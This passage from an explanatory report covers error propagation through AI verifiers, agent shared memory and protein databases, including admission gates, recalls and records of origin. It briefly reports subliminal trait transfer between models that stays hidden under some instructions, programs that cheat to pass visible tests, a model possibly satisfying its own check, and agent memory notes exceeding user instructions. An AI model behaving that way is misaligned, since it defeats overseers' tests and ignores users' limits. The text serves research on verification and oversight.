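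A model that filters its own output adds little outside information. *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* (2025) argues that such a verifier inherits the generator's biases, and *Verification Mirage* (2026) provides some direct evidence for this. In that study, models judged wrong answers that six models had given to questions about medical images, without knowing which model had written each answer. They were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models', even after the researchers allowed for some models being more lenient and some errors being more convincing.

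Suppose 30% of the generated answers are wrong, and the verifier keeps 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. About 9% of the training data will then be wrong. If the verifier shares the generator's blind spots and keeps 60% of the wrong answers, that share rises to 22%. The remaining errors are also the ones the model was already inclined to make, so training reinforces them. Using another company's model as the verifier should help, but Kohli found that judges from different companies also made correlated errors.

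Partial retraining can also preserve errors. Developers often adjust only some of a model's weights and freeze the rest. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, show in a regression model that errors in the frozen part affect both which examples pass the verifier and the final model's accuracy.

Occasional checks against the truth can help a great deal. When Egashira and colleagues used a perfect verifier in one training step out of ten, models that would otherwise have stopped improving mostly recovered. The model that learned to write fake Python still collapsed, and preventing its collapse required a perfect verifier in every second step.

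### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Models can also pick up traits from data in which these verifiers would find nothing wrong. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. They told a "teacher" model to love cats and had it continue sequences of random numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers then became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal. The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student shared the same base model, which suggests that the numbers contain patterns that influence only closely related models.

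If other traits spread this way, a developer could pass on a normative error through data containing no bad conduct or false statements. Later work suggests that the effect is real but fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, reproduced it in small Qwen and Gemma models but not in Llama 3.1. They kept only answers consisting of properly formatted three-digit numbers, which excluded any mention of an animal.

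The effect depended on the training method. LoRA is a low-compute technique that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on of adjustable size. The student picked up preferences best when the add-on was of intermediate size, and the best size varied with the preferred animal. When Nief and colleagues trained all the weights, the effect disappeared.

Whether the trait appeared also depended on the instructions given to the model. One Qwen student was trained on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. When given the standard instruction it had seen in training, which told it that it was Qwen, the student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers, compared with 9% before training. Without that instruction, it mentioned them in 13%. A developer could therefore find no sign of a trait when testing a model under one instruction, then see it appear under another.

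These results make it less likely that traits routinely pass between models through unrelated data, but they leave the question open for larger commercial models. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models that they trained through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose the service's training method.

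## Checking a claim before it is stored

A store of claims is easier to protect than a model's weights, because a person or a program can read each claim and reject it before it is stored. A trait can enter the weights through training data that looks harmless, so the developer sees nothing to reject. Protein databases have checked claims before storing them for decades, and their history shows how much effort careful checking takes.

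### What database curators ask of a claim

Swiss-Prot's low error rate depends on people reading papers. Poux, Magrane and colleagues (2014), in *Expert curation in UniProtKB*, describe how curators read the selected publications on a protein in full, try to reconcile conflicting results, and link each statement in the entry to its source. Curators can also wait for more evidence before adding a finding. Poux, Arighi and colleagues (2017), in *On expert curation and scalability*, give the example of a paper that linked variants of the gene DENND1B to asthma. The curators left it out at first because they thought the evidence insufficient, then added it in 2016 after other groups published new results.

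Curation takes a lot of labour. Over six months, five UniProt curators evaluated 4,680 papers and found 814 new ones worth curating. Poux and colleagues estimate that the whole team evaluates 50,000 to 70,000 papers a year to curate 8,000 to 10,000. They argue that curation can still keep up because at most 2% to 3% of new biomedical papers contain anything UniProt needs. But Price and Arkin found that curated databases had missed half of a sample of papers after seven years, which suggests that curation falls behind.

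Curators can also keep up with papers much more easily than with proteins. *Bioinformatics on a national scale* reported just over 550,000 sequences in Swiss-Prot in about 2017. *Empowering biological knowledgebases* (Wood, Jeffryes and colleagues, 2026) reported about 253 million in TrEMBL by 2025. Most of those proteins have no paper for a curator to read.

Databases usually give such proteins copied labels, and Schnoes and colleagues recommend a separate similarity threshold for each family. They used a cut-off score of 844 for one family of enzymes, the galactonate dehydratases, and 646 for another, the adenosine deaminases. Neither the size of a family nor the variety of its sequences helped them predict which families would have many wrong labels. Someone who knows the family therefore has to set its threshold, which is possible only if scientists have studied enough of its members.

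Databases can also avoid labeling a protein with a more specific function than the evidence supports. Sirtuin-5 is an enzyme that removes certain chemical groups from other proteins. Its relative in the malaria parasite lacks the amino acids that bind two of these groups, and removes longer ones instead. UniProt's automatic rule therefore assigns the two specific functions only to proteins that have those amino acids. It labels the others "deacylases", a general term for enzymes that remove groups of this kind. Poux and colleagues report that the rule supplies labels for more than 3,000 TrEMBL entries.

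Each of these practices has a rough equivalent for agents.

| Database practice | Equivalent for agent memory | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Read the original experiment | Open the email, log or code behind a claim, not a colleague's note about it | Checking takes time, and some claims have no such record |
| Set a threshold for each family | Demand stronger support for the kinds of claim that often turn out wrong | Somebody has to measure the error rate for each kind |
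| Claim only what the evidence supports | Store "don't ask before deleting this file", not "don't ask before acting" | The record helps with fewer later tasks |
| Wait for more evidence | Keep the claim in one agent's private notes for now | Other agents may repeat the work |

Limiting the claims in a record may be especially useful for agents, because the notes in Liang and colleagues' experiments often went beyond the user's instructions.

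### Four things a check can test

An agent's claim can pass one kind of check and fail another. One example is the false claim that Heifer International had "validated" a tool.

| What the check tests | What would probably have happened |
|---|---|
| Consistency with the source text | Heifer's two emails would have exposed the claim |
| Agreement among models | Several agents reported the endorsement, so the claim would have passed |
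| Authority of the source | The claim cited a well-known charity, so it might have passed |
| A test in the world | Asking Heifer would have settled the matter |

### Consistency with the source text

In *ConsistencyGate*, Zhang and Li (2026) built a gate that checks facts an agent extracts from a conversation. For each fact, the gate prompts a language model five times to rate how strongly the source supports it, from 0 (contradicted) to 1 (fully supported). The fact enters memory if the average rating is at least 0.7.

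To test the gate, they took 50 facts from ten long conversations and 41 from twenty shorter ones. They made a false version of each by changing a single detail, so that somebody who had moved from Sweden, for example, had now moved from Germany. These are the results for the model Qwen2.5-32B:

| | Long conversations | Shorter conversations |
|---|---|---|
| False share of stored facts, no gate | 50% | 50% |
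| False share of stored facts, with gate | 34.1% | 36.7% |
| Relative reduction | 31.8% | 26.6% |
| True facts admitted | 58% | 93% |
| False facts admitted | 30% | 54% |

The last row follows from the others. The two reductions were similar but came about differently. In the long conversations, the gate rejected most of the false facts but also 42% of the true ones. In the shorter ones, it kept nearly all the true facts but also more than half of the false ones. With three other models, the final share of false facts was between 19% and 40%.

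The gate's main weakness is in handling facts that a conversation only implies. Someone who complains about night shifts on the ward implies that she works in a hospital, but a check for explicit support may reject that fact. People mostly stated facts about themselves outright in the shorter conversations, but in the long ones they often implied them or spread them over many turns.

The gate may do worse in everyday use, because Zhang and Li had already stored the true version of every fact in memory for it to consult. On a separate set of short, unambiguous texts, the gate cut the share of false claims to 1.2%, which they regard as an upper limit on its performance.

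On those short texts, asking the model for ten ratings instead of one raised the share of admitted facts that were true by at most about two percentage points. A model that misreads a passage once will probably misread it the same way again, so the ten ratings are far from independent.

Even a perfect check of a claim against its source would miss the source's own errors. Biologists believed for years that the enzyme sirtuin-5 mainly removes acetyl groups, because early test-tube experiments had shown it removing them. In 2011, two studies found that it mainly removes two other groups, malonyl and succinyl. Later work on mice without the enzyme found that succinyl groups built up while acetyl groups stayed at their usual level. A curator who checked the old label against the early papers would have found that they agreed. Poux and colleagues say that reading papers from several research groups,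 on several species, helps to resolve such conflicts.

### How falsehoods entered a shared memory

The shared-memory benchmark that Li and colleagues released in September 2026 compares several admission rules. Teams of six agents worked on invented news, such as who had become head of the Croften county board. In each of six rounds, the agents received short documents, read the shared memory and proposed claims. The admission rule decided which claims to store. Another agent then answered a question using only the shared memory. Because the researchers had written all the documents, they knew which claims were true and which documents copied others. They ran 100 set-ups with each of four models.

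Whatever entered the memory had a large effect on the answers. When the memory held one false claim and no true one, the last agent repeated the falsehood 97% to 99% of the time. When a true claim stood beside the false one, it gave only the false answer in 15% of cases, and both answers in another 29%. A rule that rejects true claims can therefore do harm in two ways, by withholding information and by leaving falsehoods unopposed. These are the results for Claude Opus 5, the strongest of the four models:

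| What a claim needs to enter the store | False claims stored | True claims stored | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% | 44% | 73% |
| Consistency with its cited text and related memories | 100% | about 67% | 45% | 62% |
| A supporting source and no contradiction | 67% | 53% | 41% | 62% |
| Approval by a language model | 47% | 44% | 19% | 40% |
| Two independent supporting sources | 25% | 11% | 14% | 17% |
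| A recent authoritative source and no contradiction | 12% | 35% | 6% | 60% |

The consistency check came from A-MemGuard, a published defence for agent memory. With Opus agents, it rejected some true claims but no false ones, because each false claim came with a document that supported it.

Requiring two independent sources kept out most of the false claims but even more of the true ones, since many true claims had only one source. The rule treated documents with nearly the same wording as one source, so a word-for-word copy of a false document never got its claim stored. But when the copy was reworded, the rule counted two sources and stored the false claim 72% of the time.

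Comparing the meaning of the documents instead of their wording reduced that figure to 10% in a test with two of the models. But recognising copies doesn't establish whether a claim is true. Li and colleagues also tested a version of the rule that was given exact information about which documents were copies, which no real system could have. It rejected every copy, but when a second source had independently restated the claim, it stored false claims 95% of the time and true ones 90%.

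Relying on authority gave the best results overall, though the benchmark was rather favourable to it because, in the scenarios where two documents conflicted, an official record later confirmed the true one. In another group of scenarios, no authoritative support was found, so nothing was stored and the last agent never gave the right answer. The rule also depended on the label attached to each document. A reworded copy of a falsehood led to no wrong answers when it was labelled as coming from the web, but when the researchers labelled the same kind of copy as an official register document, the last agent gave the false answer 70% of the time. A real system would have to prevent agents from assigning such labels themselves.

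Li and colleagues also tested whether agents made the problem worse by restating claims they had read in the shared memory. They stopped the agents from reading the memory and stored every claim the agents proposed. Opus agents then proposed 2.2 claims per set-up instead of 8.3, but the number of false claims stored hardly changed, from 28 to 27. For Qwen3.5-9B agents, the number was 33 in both cases. Wrong answers fell by four or five percentage points.

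Nearly all the falsehoods had therefore come from the documents, and the agents' restatements mostly repeated existing claims. Repetition could still do harm under a rule that counts supporters, which might admit a false claim because agents had repeated it. A store that accepts everything admits the claim with or without that support. Li and colleagues didn't test agents' restatements with a supporter-counting rule, and six rounds also leave little time for the long chains of copies that cause the damage in the copying model.

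### What a gate's blind spots cost

Shared blind spots weaken a gate in the same way as they weaken a verifier that filters training data. If a share *p* of the proposed claims is false, and the gate passes a share *a* of the true claims and a share *b* of the false ones, the false share of what enters the store is

*pb* / (*pb* + (1 − *p*)*a*)

Suppose that agents propose 1,000 claims and 100 of them are false. A check that passes 95% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones admits 855 true claims and 30 false ones, so 3.4% of the stored claims are false. If the check misses the same kinds of errors as the agent that wrote the claims, and passes 90% of the false claims instead of 30%, then 9.5% of the stored claims are false, barely below the 10% that would be false without a check.

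With the pass rates that Zhang and Li measured, ConsistencyGate would reduce the share of false claims from 10% to 5.4% in the long conversations and to 6.0% in the shorter ones. But in the long conversations, it would also discard 378 of every 900 true claims.

Adding a second gate helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. A second gate with the same pass rates as the strict one, but independent errors, would admit nine of the 30 remaining false claims and reduce the false share to 1.1%. If it made the same errors as the first gate, it would change nothing. Models tend to make correlated errors, so the effect of using a second model as a gate will usually fall between these two cases.

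Repetition can also defeat a gate. If a gate passes a false claim 30% of the time, independently at each attempt, a claim that agents propose five times has an 83% chance of getting in at least once. Something similar happened in the shared-memory benchmark with Llama 3.1 8B agents. The rule requiring a supporting source and no contradiction refused 89% of their false claims, but they proposed about six per set-up, often restating the same one, and a single admission was enough to put a falsehood in memory. Readers encountered a memory containing a falsehood 98% as often as they would have with no rule. A gate could prevent this by keeping a list of rejected claims, but it would have to recognise them when reworded.

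### Having other models review a lesson

Agents can store their own mistakes as advice, a problem Zhu and colleagues call the self-confirmation trap. They designed a stricter procedure to prevent it. Two different models each attempt a task twice, and a third model compares the four attempts and proposes lessons. The first two models then review each lesson separately, and it enters the memory only if both approve.

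This procedure brought the share of retail lessons endorsing an agent's mistake down to 5%. An existing method, in which one model compares four of its own attempts, reached 11%. Zhu and colleagues measured what the vote contributed by having people judge a pool of proposed lessons and then comparing several ways of choosing among them.

| Lessons kept | Share of kept lessons that were correct | Correct lessons kept | Wrong lessons rejected |
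|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| Those reviewer A approved | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| Those reviewer B approved | 91.7% | 88% | 68% |
| Those both approved | 96.5% | 82% | 88% |

The two reviewers seem to have made largely different mistakes. Reviewer A approved 40% of the wrong lessons and reviewer B approved 32%. If their errors were independent, both would have approved 12.8% of the wrong lessons, and the actual figure was 12%. This is more encouraging than the results for Kohli's judges, perhaps because the reviewers had four full attempts to examine rather than just two answers. But Zhu and colleagues don't report how many lessons the pool contained, so the close match could be luck.

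The vote raised success on retail tasks by only 1.5 percentage points, from 87.1% to 88.6%. Agents with no memory succeeded 82.2% of the time, so most of the benefit came from comparing several attempts before writing a lesson. Building the memory used 85% more tokens (the units of text that models process) than plain self-reflection.

Zhu and colleagues found that correcting a wrong lesson helped agents more than removing it. Agents succeeded in 40% of attempts with the wrong lesson in place, 55% without it and 65% with a corrected version. Sending a faulty lesson back for correction may therefore be more useful than only rejecting it.

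In the procedure's last step, called "verify", the reviewers only reread the existing attempts, the task's rules and the system's responses, and no agent tries the lesson out. The responses provide some outside evidence, since a rejected payment did fail, but they can also mislead, because a system may accept an action that the rules prohibit. To test a lesson properly, an agent would have to attempt new tasks with and without it, and there would have to be a reliable way to tell which attempts succeeded.

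### Where a test in the world is cheap

Claims about code and mathematics are the easiest to test. An agent can run a program in seconds, and a proof checker can confirm each step of a formal proof whether or not the result seems plausible. But the test has to match the claim. In Vaid's experiments, programs that cheated passed the visible tests, and a valid proof may establish a slightly different statement from the intended one.

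Biologists can also run some automatic checks with little effort. *Challenges with deploying agentic AI for biomedical data integration and curation* recommends having agents work within existing software that validates biological data, including programs that draw logical inferences from formal definitions. Such software could reject an entry that contradicts a definition, but it would usually accept a wrong function in the correct format. Somebody still has to test an enzyme in a laboratory to find out what it does, as Rembeza and Engqvist did for a single class of enzymes.

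Agents have no easy way to test many of the claims they store. An agent can ask a user about a preference, but asking about every one would defeat the purpose of having a memory. Nobody can check a forecast until its date arrives. For such claims, the realistic options are to word the claim narrowly, store the evidence with it, or leave it out of shared memory.

### How databases now combine models and curators

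Wood and colleagues estimate that curated biological databases depend on only 100 to 200 full-time professional curators worldwide. In the Gene Ontology, about 1.2 million annotations that curators made from experiments support more than a billion inferred ones, an average of over 800 each. Database maintainers therefore have good reason to speed up the curators' work, and to do so carefully.

One solution is to let a model find the evidence and leave the decision to a curator. GOFlowLLM reads papers about microRNAs, short molecules that regulate genes, and follows the flowcharts that curators use. It processed 6,996 articles in under 57 hours and proposed 1,826 annotations. Each came with the supporting passage and the model's reasoning, so curators usually didn't need to open the paper. Wood and colleagues estimate that this reduced curation time by around 80%, though they describe the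 task as relatively straightforward.

In a sample, curators agreed with the model's choice of term 86.7% of the time. If that rate held for all 1,826 proposals, storing them without review would have added about 240 entries with terms the curators would dispute. Wood and colleagues know of no major curated database that accepts AI-extracted facts without human oversight, and the Gene Ontology's guidelines require a trained curator to review each such fact.

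RNAcentral, a database of RNA molecules that don't code for proteins, publishes more than 4,600 summaries written by GPT-4. The model checks each summary against its source sentences and rewrites it up to four times if it fails. Rewriting raised the share that passed from about 85% to 97%, but some of that increase could come from the model learning to satisfy its own check, and a summary that passes may still contain errors the model can't detect.

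Wood and colleagues suggest having independent models check one another's results before a curator sees them. This could save time by removing obvious mistakes, but models may share outdated beliefs. Wood and colleagues note that superseded findings persist in language models because older papers often outnumber the corrections.

The curators' time remains the bottleneck, since they also have to judge whether each new AI system works well enough to use. Adding less experienced reviewers may not solve this, because when editors assessed AI-written definitions for biological vocabularies, the more experienced ones were better at finding flaws.

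## Why corrections miss the copies, and how records of origin help

No admission check catches every wrong claim, and some claims turn out to be wrong only when new evidence arrives. By then, programs or agents may have copied the entry, and correcting it normally leaves the copies unchanged. In the protein databases, most wrong labels are not corrected even in the original entry.

### How long errors last

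After their main analysis, Schnoes and colleagues rechecked a random sample of 111 of the 1,112 NR sequences they had found to be misannotated. Three now had a correct label, one no longer had a functional label, and the other 107 (96%) hadn't changed. The study hadn't been published yet, so the submitters had no list of errors to work from. The figure therefore shows how rarely errors are ordinarily fixed, and doesn't measure how submitters respond to a complaint.

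Pop and colleagues cite a set of enzymes for which databases and papers repeatedly gave the wrong function for more than 20 years, after an initial mistake in the 1990s.

Misspellings are easier to trace than wrong functions. Promponas, Iliopoulos and Ouzounis (2015), in *Annotation inconsistencies beyond sequence similarity-based function prediction*, found 99 protein entries with "Putative" misspelled as "Putaitve". Of these, 62 fell into eight families of similar proteins, as you would expect if programs had copied the description from one protein to its relatives. Six of the eight families came from a single genome project, so some of the copying may have happened all at once. People later corrected many of the early entries, but in 2022 Goudey and colleagues found the misspelling in 83 GenBank records and 46 RefSeq records. Some of those records may be newer than 2015, so the counts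 don't show how many of the original 99 were never corrected.

A wrong function can spread the same way as a misspelling, and it can do more harm. In May 2010, an entry appeared for a fungal protein that seemed to be two proteins joined together. One half was Nup75, part of the pore through which material enters the cell nucleus, and the other was the enzyme aconitase. Promponas and colleagues found no sequencing or gene-activity data to support the aconitase half, and they blame an error in assembling the genome. Between November 2012 and April 2014, four more entries appeared that described genuine Nup75 proteins in other fungi as aconitases, though none of the four resembles one. Presumably a program matched each protein to the Nup75 half and copied the name of the other half. Correcting the 2010 entry would not correct the other four.

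### Who can correct an entry

GenBank lets only submitters change their entries because it is an archive, meant to preserve what people submitted. If a submitter has changed jobs or lost interest, nobody else can correct the entry. Pop and colleagues distinguish archives of this kind, which check data only when it arrives, from *knowledgebases*, which curators have to keep in line with current knowledge.

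RefSeq is closer to the second kind. It re-annotates selected GenBank sequences and can update its own records. But a correction in RefSeq doesn't change the GenBank entry, so a program that later searches GenBank can still copy the old label.

Goudey and colleagues report that when one record is a version of another within the same family of databases, the databases usually correct both in the same release. But when a program has copied a label from one protein to a different protein, a correction to the original often doesn't reach the copy, because nothing connects the two records.

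### Sentences that outlived their source

UniProt keeps its old releases, so researchers can trace copying between entries over time. In *Can inferred provenance and its visualisation be used to detect erroneous annotation?*, Bell, Collison and Lord (2013) split the written comments in UniProt entries into sentences and tracked each one across releases. Copying was extremely common. In 2012, UniProt's TrEMBL section contained about 26.7 million sentences but only about 8,000 different ones, so a single wrong sentence could affect thousands of entries.

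Bell and colleagues then looked for sentences that had been removed from the entries where they first appeared but remained in others. They found 8,355, of which 3,835 were still in the May 2012 release. A sentence can disappear for harmless reasons. For example, UniProt removed a sentence about how cells encode selenocysteine from its original entries because it had moved that information to another part of the record. The nine entries that kept the sentence were out of date only in format.

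To see how often the leftover copies were wrong, the researchers examined 122 of the sentences by hand. They called a copy *erroneous* if the change to the original entry should also have been made in the copy and would have affected its meaning. They called it *inconsistent* if the change affected only the wording, for example by correcting the grammar. They had used some of the 122 to develop the method, so the better sample is the 65 they picked at regular intervals from a list sorted by length.

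| Verdict on the remaining copies | All 122 | Regular sample of 65 | Those of the 65 still in the 2012 release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erroneous | 36 (30%) | 16 (25%) | 4 |
| Inconsistent | 29 (24%) | 11 (17%) | 5 |
| Possibly erroneous | 14 (11%) | 13 (20%) | 10 |
| Accurate | 28 (23%) | 20 (31%) | 12 |
| In too many entries to check | 15 (12%) | 5 (8%) | 1 |

The paper's abstract gives the inconsistent share as about 35%, which matches the table only if one includes the "possibly erroneous" sentences. The verdicts were also partly a matter of judgement. UniProt's help desk reviewed three of them, agreed with two and couldn't settle the third.

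In one case, an entry stated that a protein "may have an essential function" in making lipopolysaccharides, which are large molecules in the outer membrane of many bacteria. The same sentence later appeared in a second entry, along with other details from the first. Curators then removed the sentence from the first entry and added a note that biologists had initially believed the protein had this function. The second entry kept the sentence for another three years, or ten releases. When it disappeared, so did every other comment in the entry, so its removal may have been unrelated to the correction.

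Another 15,587 sentences disappeared from an entry and later reappeared in it, which Bell and colleagues take as a sign of conflicting evidence.

### How many copies a recall would reach

Bell and colleagues had to infer copying from identical wording. Correcting the copies directly requires a record of where each label came from. GenBank has had a field for this since 2006. Goudey and colleagues examined 123 million bacterial records and found structured information about the annotation's source in 73% of them. In about 10% of those, or nine million records, the label was based on a source record that no longer existed because a database had removed it or merged it with another.

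Goudey and colleagues probably go too far in treating the 10% as a lower bound on missed corrections. They reason that it leaves out sources that changed without disappearing, but databases also remove records because they duplicate others, and a label copied from a duplicate may be correct. The 10% does show how quickly labels can become impossible to trace back to their sources. Many other records name a source without giving its version, so a reader can't tell which label the program used.

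A small example shows what the missing 27% would do to a recall. Suppose that programs copy a wrong label from one entry to two others, then from each of those to two more, and so on for three generations. That makes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 wrong records. Fixing the original repairs one of them. If each copy has a link to its immediate source with probability *p*, then following the links reaches, on average,

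1 + 2*p* + 4*p*² + 8*p*³

records, including the original. With *p* = 73%, this is 7.7, or about half. A record in the third generation is reachable only if all three links above it exist, so a recall does worse as chains get longer. After six generations, there would be 127 wrong records and the recall would reach about 29.

Recording the original source as well as the immediate one would help a good deal, because a single missing link would then hide only one record.

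| Share of copies with a recorded source | Records reached out of 15, with links to the immediate source | Records reached, if each link names the original |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 8 |
| 73% | 7.7 | 11.2 |
| 90% | 11.9 | 13.6 |

Missing links are random in the example, but in practice they probably cluster in the output of particular programs. A recall might therefore reach nearly every copy of one error and hardly any of another.

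A recall also shouldn't delete every sentence it finds. In Bell's regular sample, 31% of the leftover sentences were accurate, either because the change to the original didn't apply to the second protein or because the identical wording was a coincidence. Automatic deletion would have removed those along with the errors. Marking the sentences for review is safer, but it again requires curators' time.

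### Recording the evidence behind a label

An *evidence code* is a standard tag for the kind of evidence that supports a label. In the Gene Ontology, one code means a laboratory assay tested the protein directly, and another means a program inferred the label. Schnoes and colleagues recommend such codes because they take little effort to add at the start and a program can filter by them.

A code can't support a recall because it doesn't identify the source, but it could stop chains of copying from forming. If programs copied labels only from entries with direct experimental support, every copied label would be one step away from an experiment. In the copying model, with 10% of entries checked and a 5% chance of a fresh error, this rule would leave between 5% and 6% of the store wrong, compared with 32% in the long run when programs copy from any entry.

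The comparison somewhat overstates the rule's benefit, because the nearest *tested* protein is usually a more distant relative than the nearest *labelled* one, so copying from it will produce errors more often. But copying would have to produce errors about 35% of the time before the store ended up as bad as under unrestricted copying.

One Gene Ontology project already works roughly like this. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes how curators use a protein family's evolutionary tree to work out on which branches the family gained or lost a function. Family members then get their labels from the tree, and every such label rests on experimental evidence for at least one related gene. When new experiments come in, curators can revise the tree instead of hunting for copies. The drawback is incomplete coverage, since these labels exist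 for 84% of human protein-coding genes but only about 49% of the genes in an average bacterium.

The Gene Ontology also shows that a recall can work when one organisation controls both the source and the labels that depend on it. When it withdrew several terms for proteins that bind histones (the proteins that DNA winds around), curators reviewed more than 2,000 annotations that used them. Since 2022, it has kept old terms and marked them as obsolete instead of merging them, adding a pointer to the replacement where there is one. This avoids dead links like those in GenBank.

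Storing confidence scores would also help. If a program assigns a label to a new protein with 90% confidence, assuming the source is right, and the source's own label was 90% certain, the new label is only about 81% certain. Most databases discard the source's score, so the program reports 90%, as if the source were certain. Goudey and colleagues propose keeping the scores, so that users could choose between a large set of doubtful labels and a small set of good ones, and curators could check the most doubtful labels first. But a score is only as reliable as the program's assumptions, as the Swiss-Prot example with a "probability of 1" showed.

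Much of this is still a proposal for the databases as a whole. *On patterns and re-use in bioinformatics databases* finds that text moves between databases that have no formal connection, and suggests that they adopt version control, the technology programmers use to track every change to a piece of code. Pop and colleagues made five recommendations in 2025:

1. Teach biologists and data scientists how errors spread from one database to another.
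2. Support research on error propagation, including measurements of the error in major databases.
3. Require records of origin that identify computed data and state how reliable it is.
4. Pay for the upkeep of databases as well as their creation.
5. Hold the field to account with regular, quantitative reviews.

Pop and colleagues had generative AI in mind, because it can produce data that looks like experimental results. The main American website for protein structures already offers five times as many predictions by the AI system AlphaFold as structures with experimental support. Pop and colleagues also point to limits that better record-keeping won't remove. Submitters supply the information about origin themselves, nobody can readily verify it, and many users ignore it. When a trained model produced a label, there may be no source to link to, because working out which training examples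 were responsible is still an unsolved research problem.

### Searching for entries that don't fit

Without any links, curators can still look for entries that differ from their neighbours. Goudey and colleagues give the example of eight nearly identical protein records, of which six name a small worm, *C. elegans*, as the organism and two name humans. The two human labels are probably wrong. But standard methods look for rarer exceptions, sometimes as few as 1% of a group, and would probably miss two out of eight. Goudey and colleagues therefore suggest also comparing entries with more distant relatives, records from other databases and typical human proteins. They didn't test this method.

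The search fails when most of the neighbours share the error. Schnoes and colleagues describe a mislabelled "mandelate racemase" that had 11 very close matches with the same wrong label, so none of the 12 would stand out. If a curator corrected one of them, the search would flag the corrected entry. Widening the search would help in this case, because the 12 are close to a group of correctly labelled fuconate dehydratases.

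Facts that don't depend on the neighbours' labels are more useful. Promponas and colleagues point out that Pfam listed a piece of the nuclear pore in a few bacteria. Bacteria have no nucleus, so those entries are suspect no matter how many of them match.

*No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about materials science, where programs collect measurements from published papers. It finds that comparing papers catches random errors when several report the same quantity, but physical laws can catch an error in a value that only one paper reports. In a test on real measurements, checking the numbers against equations they have to satisfy caught eight of ten realistic errors and pointed to the value at fault. The paper recommends that people review the most suspect values first, so that the work grows with the number of errors instead of the size of the database.

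### AI agents that look for old errors

Checking thousands of entries against their sources used to be too much work, but agents can now do much of it. Nature's *AI agents are checking the scientific literature* reported in August 2026 that agents were proving adept at finding faults in reference databases and in decades-old papers.

*Evaluating and improving AI agents for sequencing protocol understanding* (Poon, Goneos and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of a human-curated reference on how laboratories prepare genetic material for sequencing. An agent compared the entries for more than 70 protocols with the original documents and proposed corrections, which a human expert accepted, revised or rejected. Of 69 confirmed problems, 54 were mistakes by the original curators. The expert also read the sources, and the project's records don't reliably show where each correction came from,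 so it is unclear how many of the problems the agent found.

In a larger check, *Application of large language models to the annotation of cell lines* compared GPT-4o's labels with curators' labels for more than 9,000 experiments in Gemma, a database of gene-activity studies. The model was right about the mouse strain in 77% of experiments and about the cell line in 59%, so its answers could not be accepted without review. But the comparison revealed curation errors in more than 200 experiments, or about 2%. According to the study's preprint, many of these errors came from the curators' sources, and correcting Gemma does not correct those sources.

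Agents can also update old entries. *GOFlowLLM* describes a test of the curation system of the same name on 110 papers that people had annotated before 2022. The system chose the existing term for only 25 of them, mainly because a guideline change had introduced a more specific term. Reviewers checked ten of the papers and judged the system's choice correct for nine. In the tenth, the system had misread an experiment and picked a term that was too specific, which is also the most common kind of error in the protein databases.

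Agents have quickly become better at detecting errors. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, tested AI checkers on policy research. The first reasoning models found about 30% of the errors. Eighteen months later, in July 2026, the best checker found 99% in the benchmark's single-error test.

A checker that finds nearly every error can still do harm if it also raises false alarms. Suppose that 2% of 10,000 entries are wrong, as in Gemma, and that a checker flags 99% of the wrong entries and 5% of the correct ones. It will flag 198 wrong entries and 490 correct ones. A program that applied all the "corrections" automatically would add more errors than it removed.

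AI has had mixed results checking published papers for errors. The mathematician Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, had AI check a few dozen papers in areas he knew. It flagged mistakes in five, all of them real, including one in one of his own proofs. A widely shared analysis that used Claude Opus 5.5 to identify 872 alleged "major errors" in astrophysics fared much worse. Durrett (2026), in *In defense of astrophysics*, reports that an astrophysicist checked a few from papers he knew. The first on the list concerned a claim that simulations matched observations, and he considered that claim generous but supported by evidence. Durrett concludes that the AI was wrong about many of the 872.

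Human auditors make mistakes too. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a comparison in which an agent and a human audit agreed on 86% of 340 statistical claims. A third check of the disagreements found that both had made errors.

An agent that audits a database from memory could also undo a correction. Wood and colleagues give the example of STK19, a human protein that helps repair DNA but that biologists once mistook for a kinase, an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to other molecules. A model that learned from the older papers might flag the corrected label as a mistake. Poon's agents had less opportunity to make this error because they had to compare each entry with a fixed set of source documents.

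Someone still has to act on what an audit finds. Castillo-Ramirez writes that mathematicians rarely correct papers in public, and that the corrections circulate as folklore among specialists. A new reader, human or AI, therefore sees only the original paper.

### Records of origin in agent memory

Agent systems have one clear advantage over the protein databases, because the software that runs the agents can log what each agent read and wrote without relying on anybody to fill in a form. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which 936 agents from 35 laboratories shared their studies for twelve weeks. A ledger linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files behind them. Another agent can use such a ledger to check whether a number matches its file, but a matching number can still come from a badly designed experiment.

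In the first of those laboratories, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, often within hours. Speed matters a great deal because an early correction has fewer copies to reach. In the example with 15 wrong records, a correction after the first generation would have had to reach only three records.

A log of what agents read is a poor guide to what they relied on. Suppose an agent reads eight randomly chosen records before writing a new one, and a recall marks every record whose author read at least one suspect record. Once 10% of the store is suspect, 57% of new records will be suspect too, since 1 − 0.9⁸ = 0.57. The recall would soon cover nearly everything. A useful link has to connect a particular claim to the record it came from.

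Agents can write such links themselves, but the links aren't always reliable. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes AI reviewers that rarely invented evidence but often quoted passages that didn't support their reasons. Another option is to work out the links afterwards. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) does this for research reports that several agents write together. It checks a sentence from the report against the information the writing agent had, and traces a mistake back to the agent that introduced it, in some cases through the work of several agents. To recall the error, one would also have to search in the other direction, for everything that depends on it.

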